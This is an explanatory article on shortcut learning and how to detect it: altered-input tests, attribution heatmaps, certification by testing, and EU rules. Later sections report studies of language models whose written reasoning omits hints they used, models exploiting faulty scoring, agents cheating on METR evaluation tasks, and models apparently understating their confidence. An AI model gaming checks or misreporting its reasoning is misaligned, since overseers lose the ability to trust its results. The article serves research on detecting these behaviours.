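SmolVLA and π0 both failed on nearly all the crossed pairs, but success rates alone don't show whether a model followed the camera angle. SmolVLA never attempted the task that matched the angle, and the new combinations disrupted it in some other way. The four models learned from the same demonstrations, yet their shortcut rates ranged from 0% to 100%. SmolVLA-V1's rate had a standard deviation of 26 points across three training runs.

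Gerigk and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the colour of the cup and a towel in the background both matched the side. SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in every trial with the usual pairs but went to the wrong side in every crossed trial. With colour as the only cue, its shortcut rate was 17.5%, so the strength of the cue mattered. These figures come from one training run for each condition and 20 trials for each combination.

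They also developed a training method that makes the visual information about the task less stable, so that the model learns to follow the instruction. With this method, SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in all the crossed trials with the cup and towel, and π0's shortcut rate in the simulation fell from 99% to 0%. They could still train a simple classifier to identify the task from the models' internal representation of the image, so a model can contain information about a cue without basing its actions on that cue.

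### How these tests can mislead

All these tests depend on somebody suspecting the right part of the input. A program may pass tests for ten cues and still rely on another that nobody has noticed.

Changing one cue at a time can also miss shortcuts when any one of several cues is enough to produce the output. Suppose the portable machine prints a mark in two corners, and the program outputs "pneumonia" if it finds either. Erasing either mark alone doesn't change the output, so both must be erased to reveal that the program uses them. Verma's news articles are an extreme case, with hundreds of words that could substitute for one another.

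Edited inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If testers cover a mark on an image with a grey square, the output may change because of the square rather than the loss of the mark. Testers can check for this by making the same kind of edit somewhere irrelevant, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches as well as the left-right markers. If testers instead delete features and train a new model without them, the new model may do well by using features that the old one didn't use, so its score shows how well a model can do with the remaining input but doesn't show what the old model relied on.

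Mistakes in the testers' own software can also produce a convincing result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe the errors they made while testing two language models on five safety benchmarks with edited questions. One edit changed the style of the labels on the answer options. On two benchmarks, the program that scored the models never read the edited field, so the models received the same text before and after the edit. The audit would have reported that the edit had no effect, when the models had never received it. An earlier check missed this because it examined the output of a different part of the software.

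Another error made the models appear to react to the edits. The scoring software searched for the answer in one model's free-text responses, found it in only 44% of cases on one benchmark, and counted the rest as wrong. Any edit that changed how the model phrased its answers therefore changed its score, even if the answers stayed the same.

Li and colleagues introduced an error while fixing an earlier one. To classify statements as toxic or not, the new software compared the probabilities of two answers, but it searched for them only among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither answer was there, so the software defaulted to the more common class. The measured effect of rewording was then exactly zero. Li and colleagues found the error only by inspecting the probabilities for individual cases.

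Even when the software is correct, a result can have two explanations. BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, has questions for which a fair model should give the same answer when the people's demographic group changes. One model's score did not change at all, but it was only 34% on questions with three options, about what random answers would get. The model may therefore have been fair or just unable to do the task.

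Li, Fan and Zhuang present this as a single case study and do not estimate how common such errors are. Their examples suggest some easy checks. Testers can compare the exact text or image that reaches the model before and after each edit, and read some of the raw outputs. They can also run the whole procedure on data where they know the answer. Verma randomly shuffled the labels of the news articles and got an AUROC of 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected when there is nothing to learn. For an altered-input test, testers can train a model on data with a planted shortcut and see whether the test detects it.

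## Can explanations and written reasoning show why an answer was right?

An explanation can suggest which features a model relied on, but confirming this requires testing the model on altered inputs. Someone has to suspect the right feature before running such a test, and an attribution method can suggest which feature to test. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap in which the brightest areas contributed most.

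### How an attribution method works

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a neural network's output score and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule. Each unit of the network hands its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

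relevance of unit *i* = sum over units *j* of (contribution of *i* to *j* / all contributions to *j*) × relevance of *j*.

Suppose our pneumonia program gives a film a score of 10, of which one hidden unit supplies 6 and another supplies 4. The first unit received 3 from the cloudy patch and 1 from the mark, so three-quarters of its relevance goes to the patch (4.5) and a quarter to the mark (1.5). The second received 1 from the patch and 4 from the mark, so 0.8 of its relevance goes to the patch and 3.2 to the mark. The patch's total relevance is 5.3 and the mark's is 4.7, which add up to 10 because each step only divides the relevance it receives.

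If the units of this small network only add up and rescale their inputs, erasing the mark would lower the score by exactly 4.7. In larger networks, a mark's relevance can differ from the effect of erasing it, because some layers pass on only the strongest of several signals, and Lapuschkin and colleagues send all the relevance back to that one. Suppose the portable machine prints two marks, and such a layer receives 5 from the first and 4.9 from the second. The first mark then gets all the relevance, although erasing it would only reduce the signal from 5 to 4.9.

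LRP's rule also has several versions that differ in, for example, how they treat negative contributions, so one output can have more than one heatmap. Gradient methods, another common family, measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patterns in an image and classifies the summary. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The two models recognised horses almost equally well in the test photographs. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks photographs with horses above those without, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

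The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs, in both the training and the test data, had such a tag. The tagged photographs came from one website about horses, and researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

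The researchers then edited some images to check what the heatmaps suggested. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". They also compared horse photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised considerably more of the horses in the tagged group, while the network did about equally well in both.

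This is good evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, but the tag cannot explain the whole score, because four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Finding out what else the classifier used would have required looking through hundreds of heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps on the assumption that they reflect similar strategies.

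They computed an LRP map for each horse photograph in the test set, shrank it to 20 × 20 cells, and linked it to the maps most similar to it. SpRAy finds groups among the linked maps by means of a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

*L* = *D* − *W*.

*W* has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and *D* records how many links each map has. The eigenvalues of *L*, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, include one zero for each group with no links to the others. For instance, four maps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers looked for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. A person then examines some maps from each group to find what they have in common.

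SpRAy revealed four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier, which relied on the horse with its rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network needed square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. This usually produced a plain blue strip around photographs of aeroplanes, and the network had learned to use the strip. Its output changed strongly when the researchers filled the border differently. They had missed this shortcut when they inspected individual heatmaps for all 20 classes.

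### Do explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected?

The strip beside the aeroplanes shows that an explanation method can uncover a shortcut nobody had thought of, but not how often such methods miss one. To measure that, researchers have to know in advance what the model relies on.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models whose reliance on a spurious signal they could check. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often the model switched to the signal's class. They called the model "spurious" if more than 85% of the images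 switched, and "normal" if the rate stayed below 10% for every signal and class.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for four attribution methods on hand X-rays, with the hospital tag as the signal.

| Maps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
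|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on films with the tag, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious model against normal model, both on films without the tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on films with the tag, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

Testers who suspect the tag and examine films that have it will usually find it marked on the maps, as the first row shows. But the third row shows that the maps also marked the tag, though less clearly, when the model did not rely on it. An engineer who saw such a map might reject a sound model. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when testers knew what to look for.

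The second row is for an engineer who does not know about the tag and sees only films without it. A high figure means the spurious model's maps look normal, as they did with guided backpropagation. The other three figures are low, so those maps differed between the two models. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. That seems right in practice, since an engineer rarely has a sound copy of the model to compare, and a map of a film without a tag cannot show the tag.

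Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept chosen by the user. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only for other concepts, the spurious model looked like the normal one.

Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some were told about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), for models that relied on a shortcut.

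| Explanation shown | Not told of possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who saw TCAV results and knew about possible shortcuts tended to reject the models. People who saw the influential training images also gave the normal models a median rating of 3, so their doubts had little to do with the shortcut.

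These results do not contradict the discovery of the source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues had heatmaps of photographs with the tag, whereas the test for unknown shortcuts used only images without the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test LRP or SpRAy. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes another way to measure how well explanations expose unknown shortcuts and argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective.

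Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compared methods for correcting models that rely on shortcuts. They chose small datasets in which the shortcut nearly always went with the label, as often happens in medicine. Several of the methods need to know which training images contain the shortcut, so the researchers ran these methods once with the correct information and once with the groups SpRAy found. They report that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. If nearly every pneumonia film carries the mark, the few that don't will hardly form a visible group.

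Because exceptions were rare, it was also hard to choose settings for the correction methods. The validation data had few exceptions too, so which settings looked best depended on a handful of images.

The methods based on explanations generally did better than the others in this comparison, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It changes an image just enough to alter the model's answer, and then a teacher, who may be a person or a trusted model, judges whether the right answer has changed too. Suppose a model has to recognise smiles, and most of the smiling faces in its training data have a bold watermark. If making the watermark bolder on an unsmiling face changes the model's answer to "smiling", the teacher judges that the right answer is still "not smiling". The edited image joins the training data with that label, which weakens the link between the watermark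 and smiling. Bender helped to develop this method, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful. The method's success fits the evidence from the source tag, because it looks for shortcuts by changing the input.

### Better-looking explanations

If heatmaps reveal what a model relies on, developers might hope to correct a model by training it to produce better ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this idea with pictures of clothes placed on photographic backgrounds. The model had to name the item of clothing. Each version of the data had a shortcut, which was either a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, depending on the version.

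The researchers tried two kinds of training. One penalised heatmaps that highlighted anything other than the item, or rewarded heatmaps that matched its outline. The other changed the training pictures, for instance by adding versions with the background removed. To see whether the model now relied less on the shortcut, they tested it on pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts.

Training on the heatmaps raised the share of their total score that fell on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy on the randomised pictures by at most 1.6 points. Removing the background improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked best against the square and against backgrounds that closely matched the label, and less well against the tint, which also covered the item.

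The accuracy gains are probably somewhat too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method's extra training by its accuracy on the same randomised test pictures. This test set was therefore not independent. Both kinds of training had this advantage, so it does not obviously explain the difference between them.

They also tested models on pictures that contained only the item or only the shortcut. When the shortcut was the square or a strongly predictive background, training with the background removed made models better at recognising the item alone and worse at answering from the shortcut alone. Models trained on their heatmaps changed less, and less consistently.

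A heatmap is faithful if it correctly identifies what affects the model's output, and one that looks right to a person may not be. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing parts of each picture and checking whether the parts with high scores affected the output most. A heatmap that highlights the coloured square can do very well on this test if the model relies on the square. Conversely, when the background matched the label in 95% of training pictures, removing the background during training made the model more accurate and more dependent on the item, but made all six explanation methods less faithful.

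Developers who judge models by their heatmaps alone could therefore choose the wrong model. A heatmap that highlights the coloured square may correctly warn that the model uses it, but a model may still use the square when its heatmap highlights the clothes.

### Does a model's reasoning mention the hint?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not make attribution methods unnecessary. It is also an output of the model, and training that rewards correct final answers does not require the text to describe how the model reached them. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested described images they had never received.

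Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is accurate by planting a hint. They ask the same question with and without the hint, and select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added. Apart from a few chance switches, the hint caused these changes, so an accurate account of the model's reasoning should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used this test with hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

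The written reasoning of newer models sometimes shows where an answer came from. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that the task description had not mentioned. Such a remark is useful evidence that the model had the information, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the model lacked it, as the experiment with hints shows.

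### Right answers with faulty proofs

Written reasoning can also be wrong even when the final answer is right. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, gave 29 models problems about inequalities, such as finding the best constant for which an inequality always holds. One automatic judge checked the final answer, and four others looked for common faults in the steps, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few special cases. When an answer counted only if the steps also passed, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points.

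The judges were language models and could make mistakes, and models have become much better at mathematics since then. But the study shows how large the gap can be between a model's score for answers and its score for arguments. A model can try a few numbers, guess the right constant and then write a flawed proof.

A proof, whether sound or faulty, does not reveal how the model found its answer. A model may copy the answer from a hint and then write a valid proof of it. The proof establishes that the answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model would have found the answer without the hint.

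### Early commitment to an answer

If a model takes its answer from a hint and writes the reasoning afterwards, it should be committed to the answer from the start. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this early commitment to detect shortcuts that the written reasoning does not mention. It counts an answer as a shortcut if the answer passes when a hint or a flaw in the scoring is present and fails once the researchers remove it.

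Researchers created three kinds of shortcut in mathematics and programming tasks. In the first, the prompt presented the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In the second, the prompt included the answer without comment, for example as the question number, and the model had learned during training to use it. In the third, the scoring during training was faulty, and in mathematics it accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one.

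The method interrupts the model after each step of its reasoning and makes it start its answer. It then examines the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token, and measures how concentrated they are by the negative entropy,

confidence = sum over tokens of *p* × log *p*.

The confidence is 0, its highest possible value, when one token has all the probability, and −3 when eight tokens are equally likely, using logarithms to base 2. Zhang and colleagues plot the confidence after each step and calculate the area under the curve. The curve tends to rise gradually when a model works towards its answer, but is often high from the beginning when the model uses a shortcut.

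They compared this with a monitor, GPT-4o, which read the written reasoning and judged whether something was wrong. The table gives both methods' F1 scores (maximum 1) for detecting shortcuts in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers.

| Task and shortcut | Monitor that reads the text | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, hidden answer | 0.622 | 0.904 |
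| Mathematics, faulty scoring | 0.602 | 0.906 |
| Programming, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Programming, hidden answer | 0.384 | 0.748 |
| Programming, faulty scoring | 0.522 | 0.796 |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. If half of the answers were shortcuts, a method that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.667. Unlike the monitor, the early-commitment method also had a threshold tuned on validation data. Its AUROC was only 0.637 for the professor's hint in programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues find shortcuts harder to detect in programming. They attribute this to the length of the answers, which makes it harder to estimate a model's confidence in the whole answer.

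The advantage over the monitor is large, though, for the hidden answers and the faulty scoring. TRACE, an earlier method that has the model answer eight times after each step, did about as well in mathematics but took more than ten times as long.

Asking the model directly was unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether its answer would pass, models that had used the professor's hint tended to report less confidence than those that had worked the answer out. The researchers suggest that the models were hiding their confidence. A simpler possibility is that the lower confidence was reasonable, because shortcut cases are by definition those the model gets wrong without the hint, and so are likely to be harder questions.

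Early commitment can also be innocent, since a model may be able to answer an easy question immediately and write out the steps because it was trained to. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult mathematics questions, which makes this less likely in their data, but the method could produce many false alarms on easier ones. They also tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders may be unable to use the method on a commercial model if the company does not release the probabilities.

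Convincing reasoning can also mislead reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. Zhang and colleagues gave two leading reward models a mix of responses produced with and without hidden answers. Among the mathematics responses that the reward models accepted, the share with correct answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share produced without a shortcut. The gap in programming was 7.15 points. Adding a warning to responses flagged by the early-commitment method reduced the problem. But developers who train on the scores without such a check may reward a model for justifying shortcuts well.

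### When reading the record changes the score

The record of an agent's run includes its actions, such as opening files and running commands, as well as its reasoning. Evaluators who read these records can find runs that passed because the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They then have to decide how to count those runs.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, expresses its results as a time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In a June 2026 post, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. It said none of these figures was robust.

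Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, doing it properly four times, failing three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 57% if they exclude those runs, and 70% if they count them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so this task is beyond the agent's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

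None of the three rules shows how often the agent would have succeeded without cheating, which is what evaluators want to know. An agent that cheated might have been able to do the task properly, or it might have cheated because it could not. Reading the records of those runs more closely cannot settle this, because they contain no honest attempt. The evaluators have to fix the flaw that the agent exploited and run the task again.

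## Does it matter why a model is right if it passes the test?

Why a model is right matters little if it has passed the test, will only be used on cases from the same distribution, and makes decisions that nobody has to justify or learn from. People disagree about how often real uses come close to meeting these conditions. They also disagree about whether the available methods for finding out a model's reasons are good enough to require their use.

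### Certification by statistical testing

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that tested performance has to come first. Their position paper on the draft EU AI Act comes from two Austrian research institutions and TÜV Austria, a company that inspects and certifies products. They point out that nobody can predict from the training process what a network with millions of parameters will do, so any claim that it is accurate, fair or unbiased must be based on measurements of the finished model.

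They compare a model to a knife that somebody has "trained" on apples, broccoli and melons. The knife does not cut one variety of apple, and it mostly fails outside the kitchen. A buyer needs to know the probability that it will fail while someone prepares a meal in a private European kitchen. The probability may be different in a commercial kitchen.

Nessler and colleagues want certification to rest on a defined domain, minimum performance requirements and a statistical test. Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of a hospital's patients, so they define the domain by describing how to gather one random case at a time. For our pneumonia program, the description would cover the type of X-ray machine, how staff position patients, and which patients they X-ray. Engineers who didn't help build the program should all understand the description the same way.

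A risk analysis determines the minimum performance. Ordinary risk management takes the likelihood of a failure as given, but here the analysis sets a limit on it. If the hospital decides it can accept missing at most 5 of every 100 patients with pneumonia, the program must stay within that limit on random cases from the defined domain.

The testers should draw these cases after training has finished. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because a certificate is worth money and information about a fixed set would eventually reach training, if only through what the engineers remember.

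Fresh random cases are expensive, particularly for small groups. Nessler and colleagues therefore allow testers to draw more cases from critical groups and correct for this in the calculation. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients are children. A random sample of 1,000 films would contain about 50 films of children, and if the program's accuracy on them were 70%, the margin of error would be nearly 13 points. With 500 films of children and 500 of adults, the margin for children falls to 4 points. If the program is right on 95% of the adults, its overall accuracy is

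0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 95% = 93.75%,

and not the 82.5% that a plain average over the 1,000 films would give.

They also oppose rules about training data, which they call "at best futile and at worst counterproductive". A representative training set does not guarantee a fair model, and developers may get a better model by adding artificial cases or training on some groups more than others. Good training data therefore do not prove that a model is good, but examining them is still worthwhile because they may reveal a shortcut that the test data share.

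A program that relies only on the mark could pass this kind of certification. Nessler and colleagues could reply that the certificate covers only the conditions in the description, so a hospital that uses its portable machine differently would need a new test. That reply is consistent, but it assumes that the description mentions how the hospital uses the machine. They want the description to include every condition that might be relevant, but which conditions are relevant depends partly on what the model relies on. Hardly anyone would think to write "staff use the portable machine mainly for the sickest patients" unless they already suspected that the program was using the mark. Defining the domain well therefore requires knowing something about how the model reaches its answers.

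Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random testing has limits. It doesn't measure how a model responds to an attacker, whose inputs are usually not typical of the domain, and they call certifying models under changed conditions an unsolved problem. Any update can make a model better or worse, and only a new test can show which. They think testers can measure a chatbot's answers to typical first prompts, but not what users will get by rephrasing a request until they like the answer.

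*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how TÜV Austria applies the scheme. Its auditors have used and extended their catalogue of criteria since 2019, and have found problems including leakage, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of checks for changing data. Although TÜV Austria has a commercial interest in certification, its scheme doesn't rely on the test score alone. The auditors also examine how the developers gathered the data and built the model, whether the team is competent, and how it will monitor the system in use.

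### The comparison with medicine

Nessler and colleagues compare their tests to the randomised studies that measure whether a drug works. The philosopher Alex London (2019) develops this comparison further in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. If medicine accepts such treatments because studies show they help, London sees no good reason to hold diagnostic programs to a stricter standard. When causes are poorly understood, insisting on an explainable model over a more accurate one may harm patients.

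A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats were associated with sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

The comparison with drug trials is weaker than it looks. A drug trial assigns treatments at random and measures whether the patients do better. A test set, even one drawn at random, measures only whether a program's outputs match the labels. A program could be right on 95% of films and help nobody, for example because doctors had already spotted the same cases. A nearer equivalent to a drug trial would be to give the program to some doctors and compare their patients with those of doctors without it.

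The comparison with aspirin is also weaker when the program is used at another hospital. Aspirin acts on the chemistry of the human body, which is much the same in the next town, so a doctor who doesn't know how the drug works still has good reason to expect it to work there. The link between the mark and pneumonia, however, depends on the habits of one hospital's staff. Not knowing the mechanism is therefore more dangerous with the program than with the drug, and London's argument is most convincing for models that have done well at many different sites.

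Even if a model's reasons matter, explanations may not reveal them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, warn that explanations of single decisions can give doctors false assurance. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there. The model may have responded to a cloudy patch or to an irrelevant difference in brightness, but a doctor will tend to assume it was whatever she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough internal and external testing instead, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

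DeGrave and colleagues, whose Covid models had learned shortcuts, take the opposite position and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. The two groups differ partly because they consider different uses of explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with a doctor who has one patient and one heatmap. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to investigate a whole model before anybody relied on it, and they edited X-rays to check what the explanations suggested. Their results are a good argument for requiring evidence of what a model relies on, but that evidence need not come from an attribution method.

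### When the reasons matter

Knowing which features a model uses is most obviously valuable when conditions may change. Suppose one program follows the cloudy patch and is right on 90% of films whatever happens. Another follows the mark and is right on 92% as long as the hospital uses its portable machine in the same way, but on only 60% after a change. If a share *q* of the films comes after the change, the second program's average accuracy is

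92% − *q* × 32%.

The second program is the better choice only if *q* is below 6.25%, which is a little under four months of films if they arrive steadily over five years. It scores two points higher on the test, but if a change could go unnoticed for half a year, the hospital should choose the first. The hospital can make this calculation only if it knows that the second program uses the mark.

Monitoring the program in use reduces this advantage. If the hospital obtained a reliable diagnosis for every patient soon after the X-ray, it would notice the drop quickly, whatever caused it. But such a diagnosis often comes late or not at all, particularly for patients the program wrongly cleared.

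A program's reasons also determine which patients it misses. Suppose two programs each miss 20 of 200 patients with pneumonia. The program that follows the patch misses people whose patches are faint. The one that follows the mark misses people well enough to walk to the X-ray department, who are also the most likely to be sent home. A second film the next day may show the patch more clearly and so help the first group, but it won't help anyone in the second group who can still walk.

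A defender of testing can answer that the hospital should set a minimum accuracy for patients who walk in. Nessler and colleagues want such separate requirements, and consider fairness to be as measurable as accuracy. A statistical test is the right tool once somebody has named the group. But patients can be grouped in countless ways, and testers who know that the program uses the mark know which grouping to examine.

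Even a perfect estimate of a model's accuracy may not be enough to justify a decision to the person affected. If a bank rejects a loan application, its model may be right about 95% of such applicants. The applicant still cannot tell whether the model used an outdated income figure, so she has nothing to contest. Recital 171 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024 and published by the Council of the European Union, says that people should have a right to an explanation when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them rests mainly on the output of certain high-risk systems. The explanation should be "clear and meaningful" and give them a basis for exercising their rights.

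A misleading explanation would defeat that purpose. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) concludes that developers should build models simple enough to read for high-stakes decisions, which avoids having to ask whether an explanation is faithful to the model. London's objection applies if the simple model is clearly less accurate, but Rudin argues that it need not be on many tasks with well-organised records.

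Finally, the reasons matter when a model is meant to add to knowledge, because they are what researchers want to learn. A network that predicts a tumour's BRAF mutation by recognising the microsatellite instability that often accompanies it may still be useful, but its heatmaps will highlight signs of the instability rather than the biology of the mutation.

### What makes a feature wrong?

People may not be able to recognise a wrong feature, though both sides of this dispute tend to assume they can. Image classifiers often change their answer when somebody alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the classifiers are responding to real patterns that predict the label and that people do not perceive. Many researchers had treated the changed answers as a malfunction.

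In their definition, a label *y* is +1 or −1, and a feature *f* assigns each picture *x* a number, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an opponent has made the most damaging change allowed to each picture. Suppose the average is 0.3 and an invisible change can shift the feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction. The average then falls to −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust.

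"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment showing that features people can't see can carry real information about a picture's class. The researchers slightly altered the training pictures in CIFAR-10 until a trained network assigned each to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the pictures with that class. In one version, the chosen class was always the next one on the list, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 44% of the ordinary, unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. What people could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong class, so the network must have learned from the invisible changes.

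The experiment shows that a feature can be useful even if it means nothing to us. It does not show that such features will work on pictures from other collections, because the test and training pictures came from the same one.

There are three separate complaints about a feature. The first is that it is unstable, which means that, like the mark, it predicts the label here but may not do so elsewhere or next year. This complaint is about future accuracy, and evidence from other sites or altered inputs can support or refute it.

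A feature may instead be unfair. An applicant's postcode may help predict unpaid loans in every city and every year, but also act as a proxy for ethnic origin. More test data cannot resolve this objection, because it would remain even if the predictions were perfectly reliable. Resolving it requires a legal or moral judgement about what may count against a person. A statistical test can then check whether the model meets that standard.

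An unfamiliar feature is one that experts would not have used or cannot name. Being unfamiliar is not a fault in itself, and rejecting such features could discard a sign of disease that radiologists have not yet discovered. But an unfamiliar feature may also be unstable, and nobody can tell by looking at it. For example, a subtle texture in the lung may be early pneumonia or the effect of one manufacturer's software. Such a feature needs more testing at sites that use other machines.

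Another weakness of the features in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is that anyone who can edit the picture can change them without being noticed. This may be a remote danger for a program that reads X-rays inside a hospital, but it is a serious one for a program that assesses photographs of damaged cars sent in by people who want their insurer to pay.

The three complaints also do not cover every case. The chest tube is a familiar and fair feature, and it may predict a collapsed lung at every hospital. It is still the wrong feature for a program meant to find new cases, though it might be acceptable for one that counts past cases in an archive.

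### What current rules require

European law and the main professional guidance cover test data more fully than the features a model uses. The table includes Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act, the IMDRF's good machine learning practice principles, and TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item checklist for papers on models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease.

| Text | Independent test data | External test data | Evidence about the features used |
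|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Only through the Act's definition of testing data | No | No, but developers must examine the data for certain biases |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | No |
| IMDRF principles | Yes, as guidance | In proportion to risk | No specific test |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors report how they used the data | Authors report how the development and evaluation data differ | Authors report the predictors and the model, not tests of reliance |

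The two articles are binding law, but they do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. Our pneumonia program would probably fall under the later date. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

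For products such as medical devices, the same regulation allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own legislation gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so it is not yet certain how much of Articles 10 and 15 will apply to the program.

*Article 10*, as it currently appears on the European Commission's page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must also take into account the setting in which people will use the system. A developer who wants to sell a program to hospitals with different machines may therefore need data from such hospitals, but the article does not require a separately collected test set. It also allows the datasets to meet these standards in combination. Read literally, this might let a developer include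 children in the training data but not in the test data, which then could not be used to estimate accuracy on children.

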